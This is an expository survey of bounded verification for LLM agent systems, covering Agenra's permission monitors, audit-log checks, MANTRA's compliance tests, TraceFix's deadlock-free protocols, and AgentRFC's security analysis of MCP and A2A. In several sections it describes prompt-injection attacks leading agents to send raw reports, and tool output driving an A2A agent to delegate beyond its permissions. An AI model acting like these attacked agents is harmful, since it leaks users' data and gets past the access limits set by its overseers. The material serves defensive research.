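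A search can reach a useful state and still stop too early to find a violation. When Shivakumar and colleagues raised the agent's limit from one send to two and left the property unchanged, a search to eight events found a violation in which the agent sends a second message with a fresh approval. The second message adds two events, an approval and a `Send`, so a search to six or seven events would have returned `BOUNDED_SAFE` for the same faulty policy.

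`BOUNDED_SAFE` also doesn't mean that the agent will finish its task. One useful trace shows only that the policy allows at least one way to finish it.

Vacuous results are common when the bound is small. The researchers ran 24 searches with different bounds and numbers of data sources, and allowed each search to visit up to 2,000 nodes (points in the tree of possible runs). Nine searches returned a safe result, eight returned a vacuous one, and seven reached the node limit before finishing. If the analyser had reported only whether it found a violation, the eight vacuous results, nearly half of the 17 from completed searches, would have wrongly looked safe.

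The search time grows quickly with the number of events. The search visited 66,575 nodes in 0.8 seconds for six events, and 12.3 million nodes in 154 seconds for eight. If two more events multiplied the time by the same factor, a search to ten events would take about eight hours. The growth is this fast partly because the analyser does not merge sequences that lead to the same state. A version that discards nodes after visiting them needs only about 35 MiB of memory, but it still visits them all. Shivakumar and colleagues conclude that the method suits only small workflows.

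### When a wider permission breaks a workflow

Developers often change an agent's permissions after deployment, and a change that looks harmless can break a task that used to work. Shivakumar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose policy is an ordered list of two permissions. The first allows the agent to delete object B once, and the second allows it to delete object A once. For each request, the monitor uses the first permission on the list that covers the request and is not yet used up.

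Suppose a developer widens the first permission to cover either A or B.

| Requests | Original policy | After the first permission is widened |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Allows both | A uses the first permission, so the monitor refuses B |
| B, then A | Allows both | Allows both |
| A, then A | Refuses the second request | Allows both, using one permission for each |

The change blocks a legitimate sequence and allows a forbidden one. Simple tests would miss both problems because the new policy still allows deleting A alone, deleting B alone, and deleting B followed by A.

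No rule for choosing which permission to use solves the problem in general. Suppose one permission allows deleting A or B, another allows deleting A or C, and each works once. If the agent deletes A first, the monitor has to use up one of the permissions before the agent requests B or C. Either choice blocks one of those requests, which the other choice would have allowed. Barth and Mitchell proved this limitation for digital-rights licences in 2006, and Shivakumar and colleagues checked the two-permission case in Lean.

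### Certificates for workflows of every length

Agenra looks for a *simulation certificate*, which shows that the new policy allows every workflow, of any finite length, that the old policy allowed. A bounded search could compare the two policies only up to some number of calls.

Let $u$ record how often the agent has used each permission under the old policy, and let $u'$ do the same for the new policy. The certificate is a set $S$ of pairs $(u,u')$ that satisfies

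$$(u_0,u'_0)\in S$$

and, for every request $e$,

$$(u,u')\in S\ \wedge\ u\xrightarrow{e}v\ \Rightarrow\ \exists v':\ u'\xrightarrow{e}v'\ \wedge\ (v,v')\in S.$$

The first condition puts the starting pair in $S$. The second requires that whenever the old policy allows a request, the new policy allows it too, and the resulting pair is again in $S$. If the old policy allows a workflow, the new policy must therefore allow its first request. This leads to another pair in $S$, so the new policy must also allow the second request. The same argument applies to each later request, however long the workflow is.

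The widened deletion policy cannot have such a certificate. When all counts start at zero, a deletion of A uses the second permission under the old policy but the first under the new one. The old policy then allows a deletion of B and the new one refuses it, so no set $S$ can satisfy both conditions. An increase in a quota can have a certificate, because $S$ can contain every pair in which each permission has at least as many uses left under the new policy as under the old.

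Agenra doesn't search for $S$ when a change increases a quota, adds a permission at the end of the list, or swaps neighbouring permissions that never cover the same request. For other changes to policies with finite quotas, a Python program proposes a set $S$ and Lean checks it. The proofs assume that the agent starts a fresh task and makes one call at a time, and that the tools and the reviewer respond in the same way under both policies.

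Shivakumar and colleagues tested the certificates on 51 policy changes. A separate program explored every workflow and found that 21 changes preserved all of them, while 30 lost at least one. Agenra certified all 21 (16 from their structure and five with a set $S$) and none of the 30. The researchers wrote all 51 changes themselves, so these results don't show how often Agenra could certify real ones. Agenra can also fail to certify a change that preserves every workflow, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that a workflow was lost.

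They also certified one change from a real project, the open-source app-building tool Dyad, which raised its agent's free-message quota from five to ten. Dyad refunds the quota when a message fails and resets it after a time, but the Agenra model does neither, so the result covers only successful messages within one quota period.

Agenra's certificate guarantees only that a policy change preserves the old workflows, not that the new policy is safe. When the researchers raised the report agent's limit from one send to two, Agenra certified the change because the agent could still do everything it could do before, even though it could now also send a forbidden second message. A developer needs a separate safety check for newly allowed workflows, and Agenra's search provides one only up to its bound.

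### Agenra with real language models

Shivakumar and colleagues also ran agents on live tasks with no guard, with a guard they wrote by hand, and with Agenra. These trials used earlier policies, which did not require the message body to come from `Sanitize`. Under a fixed set of attacks, an agent using the language model Qwen sent the raw report in 15 of 20 unguarded runs, and an agent using Hermes sent it in 1 of 20. Either guard reduced both numbers to zero.

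The attacks also disrupted legitimate work, and the guards did not restore it. Qwen completed its task in five of the 20 attacked runs and Hermes in ten, with or without a guard. Without attacks, both completed all five runs in each condition. In further trials with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials show no security benefit from Agenra.

When the researchers replayed calls recorded during the trials, the earlier Agenra policy allowed five messages whose body came from the wrong source. The monitor had applied its policy correctly, but the policy lacked the rule about `Sanitize`. After the researchers added it, Agenra rejected all five.

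### Matching an agent's actions to its audit log

A *skill* is a package of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do, such as fetching and summarising web pages. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposed a test for the code that runs skills. The effects of a run must correspond one to one with the actions that the audit log lists as approved and executed. The test fails if an agent deletes a file without an approved entry in the log, or if the log lists a deletion that never happened.

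A follow-up by Metere (2026), *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, describes three ways to check a skill before use. Method A analyses the scripts to find every capability they could use, such as network access or writing files. Method B rejects any tool call that needs a capability the skill has not declared. Method C is a bounded check of the audit log.

In Method C, a session is a sequence of tool-call requests $e_1,\dots,e_n$, with $n$ no larger than a bound $K_{\max}$. A fixed rule admits or denies each request, and the log $L$ records the decision. The language model may request anything at any point. The solver looks for a session with

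$$\exists i\le n:\ \mathrm{world}_i\neq\mathrm{world}_{i-1}\ \wedge\ (e_i,\text{admit})\notin L,$$

which means that something in the world changed at step $i$ although the log has no admitted request for that step. Metere's theorem states that if the solver proves there is no such session, then no session of up to $K_{\max}$ requests violates the one-to-one test. The printed formula covers only half of that test, however. It would detect an action missing from the log, but not a log entry for an action that never happened.

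Metere sets $K_{\max}$ to the number of requests that can occur before the running system compares its log with the agent's effects, typically about 100. Longer sessions rely on that comparison, and the system aborts the session if it finds a mismatch. The comparison gives weaker protection than a proof before deployment, because the system may detect an unrecorded email only after the agent has sent it.

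The property requires accurate records but does not require the recorded actions to be harmless. The calendar agent's disclosure of a medical appointment would satisfy it as long as the log contained an approved entry for the email. If the model lets the world change only when the rule admits a request, and always logs that decision, the model excludes violations by construction, so the check could not detect a fault in the real logging code. Metere assumes that the code running the skills is correct and leaves its verification to future work.

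For example, Metere reports that the solver Z3 found no violation in sessions of up to 100 requests for a skill that fetches and summarises web pages. The code that Metere published with the method checks the possible sequences one by one instead of using a solver. With the skill's three declared capabilities plus one symbol for anything undeclared, there are $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, sequences of 100 requests. Metere estimates that enumeration is practical for up to about eight requests with ten capabilities. Users could connect Z3 to the published code, but without it they could not reproduce the reported result. A deployer who receives a certificate from Method C should therefore check which tool produced it and at what bound.

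### Finding mistakes in compliance tests

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses bounded search to check tests for agents rather than the agents themselves. The system starts from a written manual, such as a company's rules for buying hardware. A language model writes a task for an agent, along with checks on the agent's trace. The checks specify which calls must appear in the trace, which must not, and the order of certain calls. The language model also writes a separate *world model* of the same rules, which describes when each tool may be used and what it changes. The checks or the world model could contain mistakes, so a solver looks for traces of up to 16 calls on which the two conflict.

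In one search, the solver looks for a trace that passes all the checks but uses a tool when the world model forbids it. Such a trace suggests that the checks are too weak or that the world model is too strict. In the other, it looks for a trace that the world model allows and that fails exactly one check. For check $c_j$, the formula is

$$W^{h}\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{i\neq j} c_i^{h}\ \wedge\ \neg c_j^{h},$$

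where $W$ is the world model and $h$ is the bound on the number of calls. A solution suggests that $c_j$ is too strict or that the world model is too permissive.

Anand and colleagues give an example in which an employee requests a computer monitor that is in stock. The checks required the agent to look in the inventory and assign a warehouse worker to collect the monitor, but not in any particular order. The solver found a trace in which the agent assigned the worker first. This violated the world model, and the system added a check that the inventory call must come first.

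The new check, as printed, requires only that some inventory call come before some assignment. The agent could still pass by assigning a worker, looking in the inventory and then assigning a worker again. The world model would forbid the first assignment, so unless another check excluded this trace, another search with a bound of three could find it. This is a good reason to repeat the search after every repair, as MANTRA does.

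An ordering check can also pass vacuously, depending on its wording. In MANTRA, a check with `after` requires call B to come after call A only if B occurs, so an agent that never makes call B passes. A check with `follows` requires both calls to occur, in the right order.

When the solver finds a disagreement, a language model decides which side is wrong and proposes a repair. Anand and colleagues allowed up to five rounds of repairs. They generated 703 test cases from six manuals, with 13 to 148 tools each. The automatic process validated 297 cases. The researchers inspected them all and removed 12, leaving 285.

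The checks and the world model could agree with each other and still not match the manual, because the same language model could misread a rule the same way twice. Anand and colleagues found no such case in their inspection. They chose a bound of 16 because most tasks needed only a few steps and longer searches took much more time. They acknowledge that conflicts in longer traces may go undetected.

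They then ran the 285 tests on agents built with six language models, and none complied with the procedures very consistently. In 76 percent of the failed checks, the agent had left out a call the check needed.

### What a deployer can claim

The table lists the strongest claim that each result supports if its assumptions hold.

| Result | Bound | Supported claim | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alloy model by Doshi and colleagues | Not stated | The policies remove leaks from the modelled traces and leave useful ones | Whether a working agent enforces the policies |
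| Agenra search by Shivakumar and colleagues | Eight events in the report example | The monitor allows no forbidden send, and the agent can deliver the report | Longer runs |
| Agenra certificate by Shivakumar and colleagues | None | The new policy allows every workflow that the old one allowed | Whether those workflows, or any new ones, are safe |
| Method C by Metere | 100 requests in the example | No modelled action lacks an approved log entry | Whether the approved actions are harmful |
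| MANTRA by Anand and colleagues | 16 calls | The search finds no remaining conflict between the checks and the world model | Whether an agent follows the manual |

Agenra's search comes closest to showing whether the system in use can perform a forbidden action, which is what a deployer usually wants to know. It has a stated bound, confirms that the agent can still do its job, and runs the monitor's own decision code. Its main weakness is the short bound of eight events, which is enough for one report delivery with room for a second message but far too few for a long coding task.

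## Bounded checks of protocols between agents

When several agents work at the same time, the group can get stuck even if each agent follows its instructions, because one acts earlier or later than the designer expected. A check therefore has to cover the possible orders of the agents' steps as well as each agent's choices.

### Interleaving

An *interleaving* is one possible order of all the agents' steps that keeps each agent's own steps in sequence. Two agents that take five steps each have 252 interleavings, three have 756,756, and four have about 11.7 billion. The interleaving that occurs depends on how fast each language model and tool responds, so it can change from run to run even if every agent makes the same decisions.

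Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, describe a case from a simulated software project. A developer agent locks the code repository and then the build server. Another agent, which runs the automated tests, locks them in the opposite order. If either agent gets both locks before the other starts, both finish. If each gets its first lock before the other gets its second, each waits for a lock that the other will never release. This is a *deadlock*, a state in which some agents have not finished and no agent can take another step. Ordinary tests would miss it if the developer agent always happened to finish first.

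A run can also fail when every message is correct but an agent reads them in the wrong order. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, give the example of a planner that sends a plan to a reviewer and an executor. Both report to an orchestrator, which should read the reviewer's critique before the executor's result. If the orchestrator instead reads whichever message arrives first, it may read the executor's result first, and the run can then no longer finish as the workflow specifies.

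In a formal model, the choice of which agent moves next is one more thing that the model leaves open. If $T_i$ describes the steps that agent $i$ can take, the system as a whole can take the steps

$$T(s,s')\iff \exists i:\ T_i(s,s').$$

A deadlock is a state $s$ that has no successor $s'$ even though some agent has not finished. Avoiding deadlock is a safety property, because a finite trace is enough to show a violation.

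### From a task description to a checked protocol

TraceFix designs a coordination protocol for a group of agents, checks it and then runs the agents under it. It works in six stages.

1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes a *topology*, which lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels between them. Each channel is a queue with a fixed list of message labels. Ordinary code rejects a topology with obvious errors, such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.
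2. The language model writes a process for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary program code. The process contains the agent's coordination steps, such as sending a message or acquiring a lock. Where the agent has a decision to make, for example whether to approve a draft or ask for changes, the process lists both options.
3. A translator converts the processes into TLA+, a language for describing states and transitions. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, then searches every reachable state, including every interleaving and every decision.
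4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the counterexample and revises the processes, and TLC searches again.
5. Once TLC finds no violation, TraceFix copies each agent's process into that agent's prompt.
6. While the agents run, a monitor rejects any coordination step that the topology doesn't list, such as a message on an undeclared channel.

TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock, that no deadlock occurs, and that no locks are still held and no messages are left unread when the agents have finished. It does not check the quality of the agents' work.

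This kind of model assumes more about the agents than the model of the constructed agent with three tools, which allowed any call at any time. In TraceFix, the language model can choose freely only where its process lists several options. Everywhere else, the model being checked assumes that the agent takes the next step in its process.

### The queue bound

If a queue could grow forever, the model would have infinitely many states and TLC could not finish. TraceFix therefore sets a bound $B_c$ on the number of waiting messages in each channel $c$. The default is three. TLC checks the bound as one more property,

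$$\Box\ \forall c:\ |Q_c|\le B_c,$$

where $Q_c$ is the queue and $\Box$ means "always". If a fourth message can join a queue, TLC reports a violation and the trace that leads to it.

Like CBMC's unwinding assertion, this report shows when the search has left out runs that go past the bound, such as a run that deadlocks only after the fourth message.

If no queue in the model ever holds more than three messages, a higher bound adds no new states, so a successful check holds for queues of any size. Xia and colleagues repeated the check on five hard tasks with bounds of three, five and seven. Four tasks passed at all three bounds, as this argument predicts, and the check of the fifth timed out at all three.

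TraceFix sets no limit on the number of steps. TLC keeps exploring until it finds no new states, so a completed search covers runs of every length in the model. But the number of agents is fixed, so a result for three builders does not guarantee the same result for four.

### The message that nobody reads

A common fault in the generated protocols was a coordinating agent that exits too early. It expects one message from each of $N$ other agents, so it stops after receiving $N$ messages. If a tool fails or a reviewer asks for changes, one of those agents has to repeat a step and sends message $N+1$, but the coordinator has already exited and never reads it.

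TLC found this fault in a task where seven agents write a survey paper. Four researchers request figures from a data analyst, a reviewer comments on their sections, and an editor-in-chief assembles the paper. The data analyst answers one request from each researcher and exits. The reviewer then asks researcher D to revise a section. D needs new figures and sends the analyst a fifth request, which leaves three agents waiting.

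| Agent | Waiting for | Why it never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher D | New figures | The data analyst has exited |
| Reviewer | D's revised section | D is waiting for figures |
| Editor-in-chief | Approval of the last section | The reviewer is waiting for D |

The counterexample has 97 steps. TLC explores short runs before long ones, so a search that stopped after 50 steps would probably have missed the deadlock. Testers would miss it too if the reviewer accepted every section on the first attempt.

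The language model repaired the protocol by replacing the count with a record of which researchers have finished. The data analyst now accepts requests from the researchers in any order and exits only when all four are done. The reviewer had a similar fault, which needed a second repair. TLC then searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

Another common fault is that an agent should accept either of two messages, such as an approval or a request for changes, but commits to one before checking what has arrived. If the other message comes, the agent waits forever. The fix is to make the agent check and choose in a single step that no other agent can interrupt.

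### How often the repairs worked

Xia and colleagues tested TraceFix on 48 tasks of their own, drawn from 16 scenarios such as software builds, medical consultations and a shared pharmaceutical laboratory. Claude Opus 4.6 designed the protocols. TLC verified 30 of them at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Fourteen of the 16 easy tasks passed at the first attempt, but only four of the 16 hard ones did.

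The final models had between 30 and 7.7 million states, and TLC searched each in under 60 seconds, with a median below one second. The design work for each task took about ten minutes and cost \$4.33 on average.

Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. The early exit accounted for six of these and the premature choice between messages for seven. All nine tasks that used only locks passed at the first attempt, because the language model used the standard remedy of having every agent acquire locks in the same order. The difficult cases combined messages with retries, conditions or multi-step exchanges.

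The final pass rate was 100 percent, so the repairs converged on these tasks. However, some of the 48 protocols may still not do what their task descriptions intended, because the language model could change the processes until TLC reported no errors.

### Running agents under a verified protocol

Xia and colleagues then ran agents on all 48 tasks in simulated environments under four setups. In the topology-monitored setup, the agents' prompts contained the verified protocol, and the monitor checked each coordination step. In the prompt-only setup, the prompts were based on the protocol, but the monitor checked only that each tool existed. In the mediator-enforced setup, a separate program handled all locks and messages for the agents. In the chat-only setup, the agents shared a chat room and had no locks or channels.

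The table gives the results for agents that used gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per setup. Some runs included one or two deliberate tool failures.

| Setup | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology-monitored | 8.8% | 89.4% | 81.5% |
| Prompt-only | 21.1% | 86.2% | 69.7% |
| Mediator-enforced | 4.5% | 78.4% | 44.7% |
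| Chat-only | 32.6% | 75.0% | 29.3% |

(A *livelock* is a run in which the agents keep acting but make no progress.)

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks and livelocks, but fewer than half of its runs met every objective. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator had no way to adapt, while agents under the topology monitor could try something else. A deployer therefore has to decide which kind of failure is worse. If an agent controls laboratory equipment, for example, leaving a job unfinished may be better than improvising.

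The topology-monitored and prompt-only agents both had instructions based on a verified protocol, so the gap between 8.8 and 21.1 percent reflects the effect of the monitor rather than the value of verification. The monitor rejected 1,354 coordination attempts in the 432 runs, or about three per run. With the weaker gpt-5-nano, it rejected 2,350.

Xia and colleagues compared two versions of the protocol on each of 15 tasks, one that had passed TLC and one that had failed. Both ran under the topology monitor, in 270 runs total. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1 percent of runs with the failed versions (about 42 runs) and 14.1 percent with the verified ones (about 19). The average share of objectives met was 72.6 percent with the failed versions and 82.1 percent with the verified ones. Verification helped most when one or two tools failed and least when none did. This fits the faults that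 TLC found, many of which appear only after a retry.

One of the 15 tasks was the software project with the repository and the build server. Both versions met every objective when no tools failed. The version that had failed the TLC check met 79.2 percent of its objectives with one tool failure and 70.8 percent with two, while the verified version met them all. None of the faulty version's nine runs counted as a deadlock or livelock, although TLC had shown that a deadlock was possible. Each version had only three runs at each failure level, so the runs could easily have missed a rare interleaving.

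These experiments used simulated tools and two small language models, so the rates may be quite different for stronger agents. Xia and colleagues also tried a single agent that did all the work in sequence, which removes the interleavings. Each run cost about \$0.10 instead of \$0.19 but took about 304 seconds instead of 93.

### Why agents still get stuck

Even the verified protocols left 14.1 percent of runs in the paired comparison stuck. One cause is that the monitor enforces less than TLC checked. TLC checked processes whose steps come in a fixed order, but the monitor only asks whether the topology permits each step. If $E$ is the set of permitted coordination steps, the monitor accepts every trace $\tau$ with

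$$\tau\in E^{*},$$

which means any sequence of permitted steps in any order.

Suppose the protocol requires two agents to lock the repository before the build server, and the topology allows both agents to use both locks. If one agent locks the build server first, it departs from the protocol, but the monitor lets it continue because the topology permits each of its steps. The two agents can then deadlock as they did before the repair. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks in the topology-monitored runs to departures of this kind. They suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's position in its process and reject steps that come too early or too late.

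The other cause is that TLC did not check liveness. If a reviewer rejects every draft, the agents can revise forever. There is always a next step, so the run never deadlocks, and every queue can stay short. Xia and colleagues left liveness out because a reviewer may have good reasons to keep rejecting a draft, and requiring every run to end would rule out legitimate protocols. Their runtime figures count deadlocks and livelocks together, so it isn't clear how many of the stuck runs a stricter monitor would have prevented.

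Bollig and colleagues avoid the problem of step order by giving the language model less control. Their tool, ZipperGen, takes one global workflow written by a developer and derives a local program for each agent. The program controls when the agent sends and receives messages, and calls the language model only to fill in content or make a decision that the workflow assigns to it. The agent that decides whether a loop continues must tell the other participants each time, so the data analyst in the survey task could not have exited before the last revision. They proved in Lean that the local programs never deadlock. The proof needs no search or queue bound, and it also covers workflows that a language model writes during a run, but it does not cover the quality of the agents' answers.

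### Simpler models, narrower guarantees

Five of the 29 repair attempts in TraceFix followed a search that ran out of time, all on hard tasks with retries and many possible decisions. These repairs lowered the queue bound or simplified the retries in the model, while the simulated environment kept the full retry behaviour.

A simplified model can pass a check because the simplification removed the difficult runs. Suppose a real agent may retry a failed tool call three times, but the model allows only one retry. A completed search then shows that one retry cannot cause a deadlock, but it provides no evidence about the second or third. This omission is serious when retries often cause deadlocks. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee still holds for the repaired model but covers less of the original task. In their paired comparison, verification clearly helped on tasks that had failed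 because of a deadlock. Of the two tasks that had failed because of a timeout, it made no difference on one and a moderate difference on the other.

A flexible manufacturing task is among the 48 verified tasks, with 775,000 states, but it is also the task that timed out at all three queue bounds when the researchers allowed 300 seconds. They connect this to the lower bounds and simpler retries that some hard tasks needed. If TLC treats the bound only as a property to check, lowering it should not by itself shorten a successful search, because the reachable states stay the same. Either the protocol must have changed as well, or the bound must have cut off some runs. A report on such a check should therefore state which retries and decisions the designer removed, as well as the final bound.

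### Checking protocols that many agents share

TraceFix checks a protocol for one group of agents. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) checks five public protocols that connect agents and tools from different companies. The two best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to access tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which they use to delegate tasks to each other.

They wrote 11 security principles as properties for TLC to check. For example, an agent must not delegate a permission that it never had:

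$$\mathrm{delegated}(a,b)\subseteq \mathrm{original}(a),$$

where the left side is the set of permissions that agent $a$ passes to agent $b$. Another principle requires a system to revoke credentials when a session closes.

To build the models, Zheng and Zhang extracted rules from the protocol documents and recorded whether each rule was mandatory, recommended or optional. They also labelled every step in the models as part of the protocol, an event in the environment or an action by an attacker, so a reader of a counterexample can see whether the problem can occur without an attacker. They ran a separate search for each principle because TLC normally stops at the first violation.

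The searches found 33 violations at the level of the specifications, out of 55 combinations of protocol and principle. Many of these are gaps in a protocol's design rather than breaches of its own rules. For example, A2A sets no limits on what an agent may delegate further, so a violation of the delegation principle shows a gap in the design. MCP does require servers to clean tool output, and Zheng and Zhang found that the reference software broke this rule. They distinguish between the two kinds of violation, which is necessary for interpreting the total of 33.

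### Replaying counterexamples on real software

Like Shivakumar and colleagues, Zheng and Zhang replayed counterexamples outside the model. Their adapters translate each step of a TLC trace into a call to a real software library. The test then checks whether the software has violated the same principle that the trace violates in the model. They ran 42 tests on reference libraries and official servers. Some executed calls, and others inspected the source code for a missing safeguard.

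A successful replay is strong evidence because it reproduces the violation in real software. A failed replay is harder to interpret, since the model may be wrong or the software may be stricter than its specification.

Zheng and Zhang label a counterexample `MODEL-FAIL` when the model itself caused it. Suppose a protocol forbids messages after a session closes, but the person who built the model overlooked that rule. TLC could then correctly find a violation in the model that is a false alarm about the protocol, because it depends on a message the protocol forbids. A separate label, `AMBIGUITY-FAIL`, is for cases where the documents allow more than one reading. Zheng and Zhang don't report how many counterexamples got either label, so a reader cannot work out the rate of false alarms.

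*AgentRFC* describes its results as preliminary, and a later study gives a reason for caution. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, examined the same five protocols a few months later and reported 35 findings and 80 implementation tests. *AgentRFC* had used ANP as its example of an underspecified protocol, with a minimal message format and vague session rules. In the later study, ANP passed the checks on message format and sessions and had the strongest built-in security mechanisms of the five. The protocol or the documents used may have changed in the meantime. Either way, such a verdict applies only to the documents from which the researchers built the model.

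### Failures that appear when protocols are combined

A deployed agent often uses several protocols at once. It might call a tool through MCP and pass the result to another agent through A2A. A *bridge* carries information between the two protocols, but neither specifies how it should behave. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that analyzing MCP and A2A separately misses failures that arise when they are used together. In one of their examples, an agent has no access to a sensitive tool but delegates a harmless-sounding task to an agent that does. A2A permits the delegation and MCP permits the tool call, so the first agent can use the tool indirectly even though nobody granted it access.

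Zheng and Zhang built five models that each combine two protocols, or two copies of one protocol, with a bridge. One property requires that a fault on one side must not increase permissions on the other:

$$\mathrm{tainted}\ \Rightarrow\ \forall b:\ \mathrm{current}(b)\subseteq\mathrm{original}(b),$$

where "tainted" means that unsafe content from the first protocol has reached the bridge, and $b$ is any agent that uses the second. TLC found a trace in which text from an MCP tool enters the bridge and leads an A2A agent to delegate more than its original permissions. Another property requires at least one of the two protocols to record what the bridge does. Of 21 such properties, TLC found violations of 20.

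Zheng and Zhang state that analyzing each protocol alone could not detect any of the 20. That is true of the complete traces, because a model of MCP contains no delegation and a model of A2A contains no MCP tools. But the individual checks had already shown that MCP's reference software let unsafe tool output through and that A2A set no limits on delegation. The combined models add a concrete path from one weakness to the other.

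The figure of 20 out of 21 also depends on what the models allow the bridge to do, since the protocols don't restrict it. Zheng and colleagues addressed this in the later study by listing what each bridge may read, write and do. They also included properties that a well-behaved bridge should satisfy, such as never creating a login of its own. TLC found violations of 30 of the 43 security properties in eight combined models. The researchers tested only two of the eight combinations on real software, so the evidence for the other six comes from models alone. They also warn against treating their results as estimates of how common such failures are.

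The bounds in both studies are small. *AgentRFC* uses two or three agents and two permissions, and the later study limits most searches to 12 operations or fewer. A violation found within these bounds is still a violation, but most of the properties that passed might fail in a larger system. The exception is the one combined property that held in *AgentRFC*, which the model's construction guarantees. Zheng and colleagues describe TLC as a generator of bounded counterexamples and don't claim a proof for larger systems. They also combined only two protocols at a time, because a third would have made the searches much larger.

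Getting a fault repaired can be hard even after a search has found it. The maintainers of MCP and A2A can each fix their own protocol, but Zheng and colleagues found that the bridge was no protocol's responsibility.

### A model check of a different kind

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analysed A2A alone, under the stricter assumption that every participant obeys all mandatory and recommended rules and switches on every optional safeguard. They counted only weaknesses that remain under those conditions.

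Language models helped turn the specification into a model with 37 states and 76 transitions. A language model then looked for weaknesses in it, without searching every state as the model checker TLC would have done. Five runs produced 17 candidates, of which an automated review kept 16. The researchers confirmed 11 of these, removed one duplicate and rejected four as false alarms, for a precision of 73.3 percent. The reported F1 score of 84.6 percent, which combines precision with recall (the share of real weaknesses found), implies a recall of 100 percent, but that figure can cover only weaknesses among the candidates. Nobody knows how many others the language model missed, and the result does not guarantee that the remaining behaviour is safe.

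Lotfi and colleagues checked three of the 11 findings with Alloy or TLC. In each case, the checker found a counterexample with A2A's existing protections in place, and none after they added their proposed safeguard. One of the eight findings they did not check this way is a deadlock through circular delegation, in which one agent passes a task to another, which passes it back, and each waits for the other. Allegrini and colleagues describe the same danger. A search like the one in TraceFix could determine whether A2A's rules allow this deadlock, since two agents and a few messages are enough to create it.

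## Whether small cases reveal the important violations

Most bounded checks of agents are small. Shivakumar and colleagues searched up to eight events, Zheng and colleagues kept most of their searches to 12 operations or fewer, and Anand and colleagues stopped at 16 calls. These results are much more useful if faults tend to show up in small cases. Daniel Jackson, the computer scientist who designed Alloy, is associated with the *small-scope hypothesis* that most faults have a counterexample in a small instance of the system. The *scope* is the limit on the instance's size, such as three agents and four messages.

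The hypothesis is a generalisation from experience, and no general test can replace it. *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) proves that, even for a simple class of logic programs, no algorithm can decide for every program and every size $n$ whether passing all tests up to size $n$ means that the program is correct. A model with finitely many states is easier to check, because a search can in principle visit them all. For other models, a developer has to rely on evidence about systems of the same kind.

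### From "none found" to "probably none"

Suppose a completed search finds no small counterexample. To conclude that there is probably no counterexample of any size, a developer needs four premises:

- Most faulty systems of this kind have a small counterexample.
- The system under examination resembles the systems that provided the evidence for this.
- The search was large enough to include those small counterexamples in every respect, including steps, agents, messages and data values.
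- The system was not very likely to be faulty in the first place.

A short calculation shows how these fit together. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a violation. Let $q$ be the probability that the search would find a violation if there is one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a violation is

$$P(\text{violation}\mid\text{none found})=\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

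With $p = 0.5$, a clean search lowers the probability of a fault from 50 to about 9 percent if $q = 0.9$, but only to 41 percent if $q = 0.3$. If the system was probably faulty to begin with, even a good search leaves a lot of doubt. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.9$, the probability is still 47 percent after a clean search. Such a high starting value is plausible. In TraceFix, only four of the 16 protocols that a language model wrote for hard tasks passed the model checker at the first attempt.

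The small-scope hypothesis is that $q$ is high for small bounds. It does not concern $p$, and $q$ depends on both the kind of system and the bound.

### Seeded faults in data structures

The classical way to measure $q$ is to put faults into a working program and count how many of them small tests detect. Andoni and colleagues did this in 2002 for data structures, the trees, lists and tables in which programs store information. *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, a fuller report by Marinov, Andoni and colleagues the next year, covered ten data structures written in Java. A tool made 200 to 300 altered versions of each, 2,595 in total, by making small edits, such as replacing a plus with a minus or one variable with another. The researchers then ran every altered version on every valid input up to a given size and compared its output with the original's.

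For a search tree, size three means at most three nodes and three possible values, which gives 15 trees. The largest sizes with full results were five for three of the structures and seven for the other seven. At those sizes, the tests detected between 89 and 99.6 percent of the altered versions, and more than 90 percent for eight of the ten structures.

The true detection rates are probably higher, because some edits change the code without changing what it does, and no test can detect those. The lowest rate was for the Fibonacci heap, a structure for retrieving the smallest item quickly, but every undetected version that the researchers inspected was equivalent to the original. For the structure with the second-lowest rate, they raised the size from seven to eight and detected no additional edited versions.

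This is good evidence that small inputs reveal most small coding mistakes in data structures. Seeding the faults also avoids a bias in bug reports, which omit faults that nobody has found. But one-symbol edits may not resemble design mistakes, and researchers still disagree about how closely seeded faults match real ones. Marinov and colleagues also had some evidence from real faults. Exhaustive testing had earlier revealed bugs in the original version of one of the ten structures, which came from a system for locating services on a network.

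The results also show that it is easy to stop at too small a size. For five of the ten structures, the last increase in size still exposed faults that smaller inputs had missed. For the search tree, tests on trees of up to four nodes executed every line of the removal code, but one faulty version passed them all. Its fault was in a loop and had no effect until the loop ran twice, which requires a tree of five nodes.

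The constructed agent's monitor has the same problem. Runs of up to six calls execute every part of the monitor, including the step that drops the oldest entry from its list, but the violation takes at least seven calls. A test suite that uses every tool and triggers every rule is therefore not evidence that the bound is large enough.

Random inputs sometimes did better than exhaustive small tests. Marinov and colleagues compared exhaustive tests with an equal number of inputs drawn at random from a larger set. When the exhaustive tests were one size smaller, the random inputs did worse for five structures, equally well for three and better for two.

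Oetsch and colleagues repeated the experiment with answer-set programs, which are logic programs whose solutions a solver computes. They used benchmark problems from a solver competition and found that testing within a rather small scope often caught every altered version.

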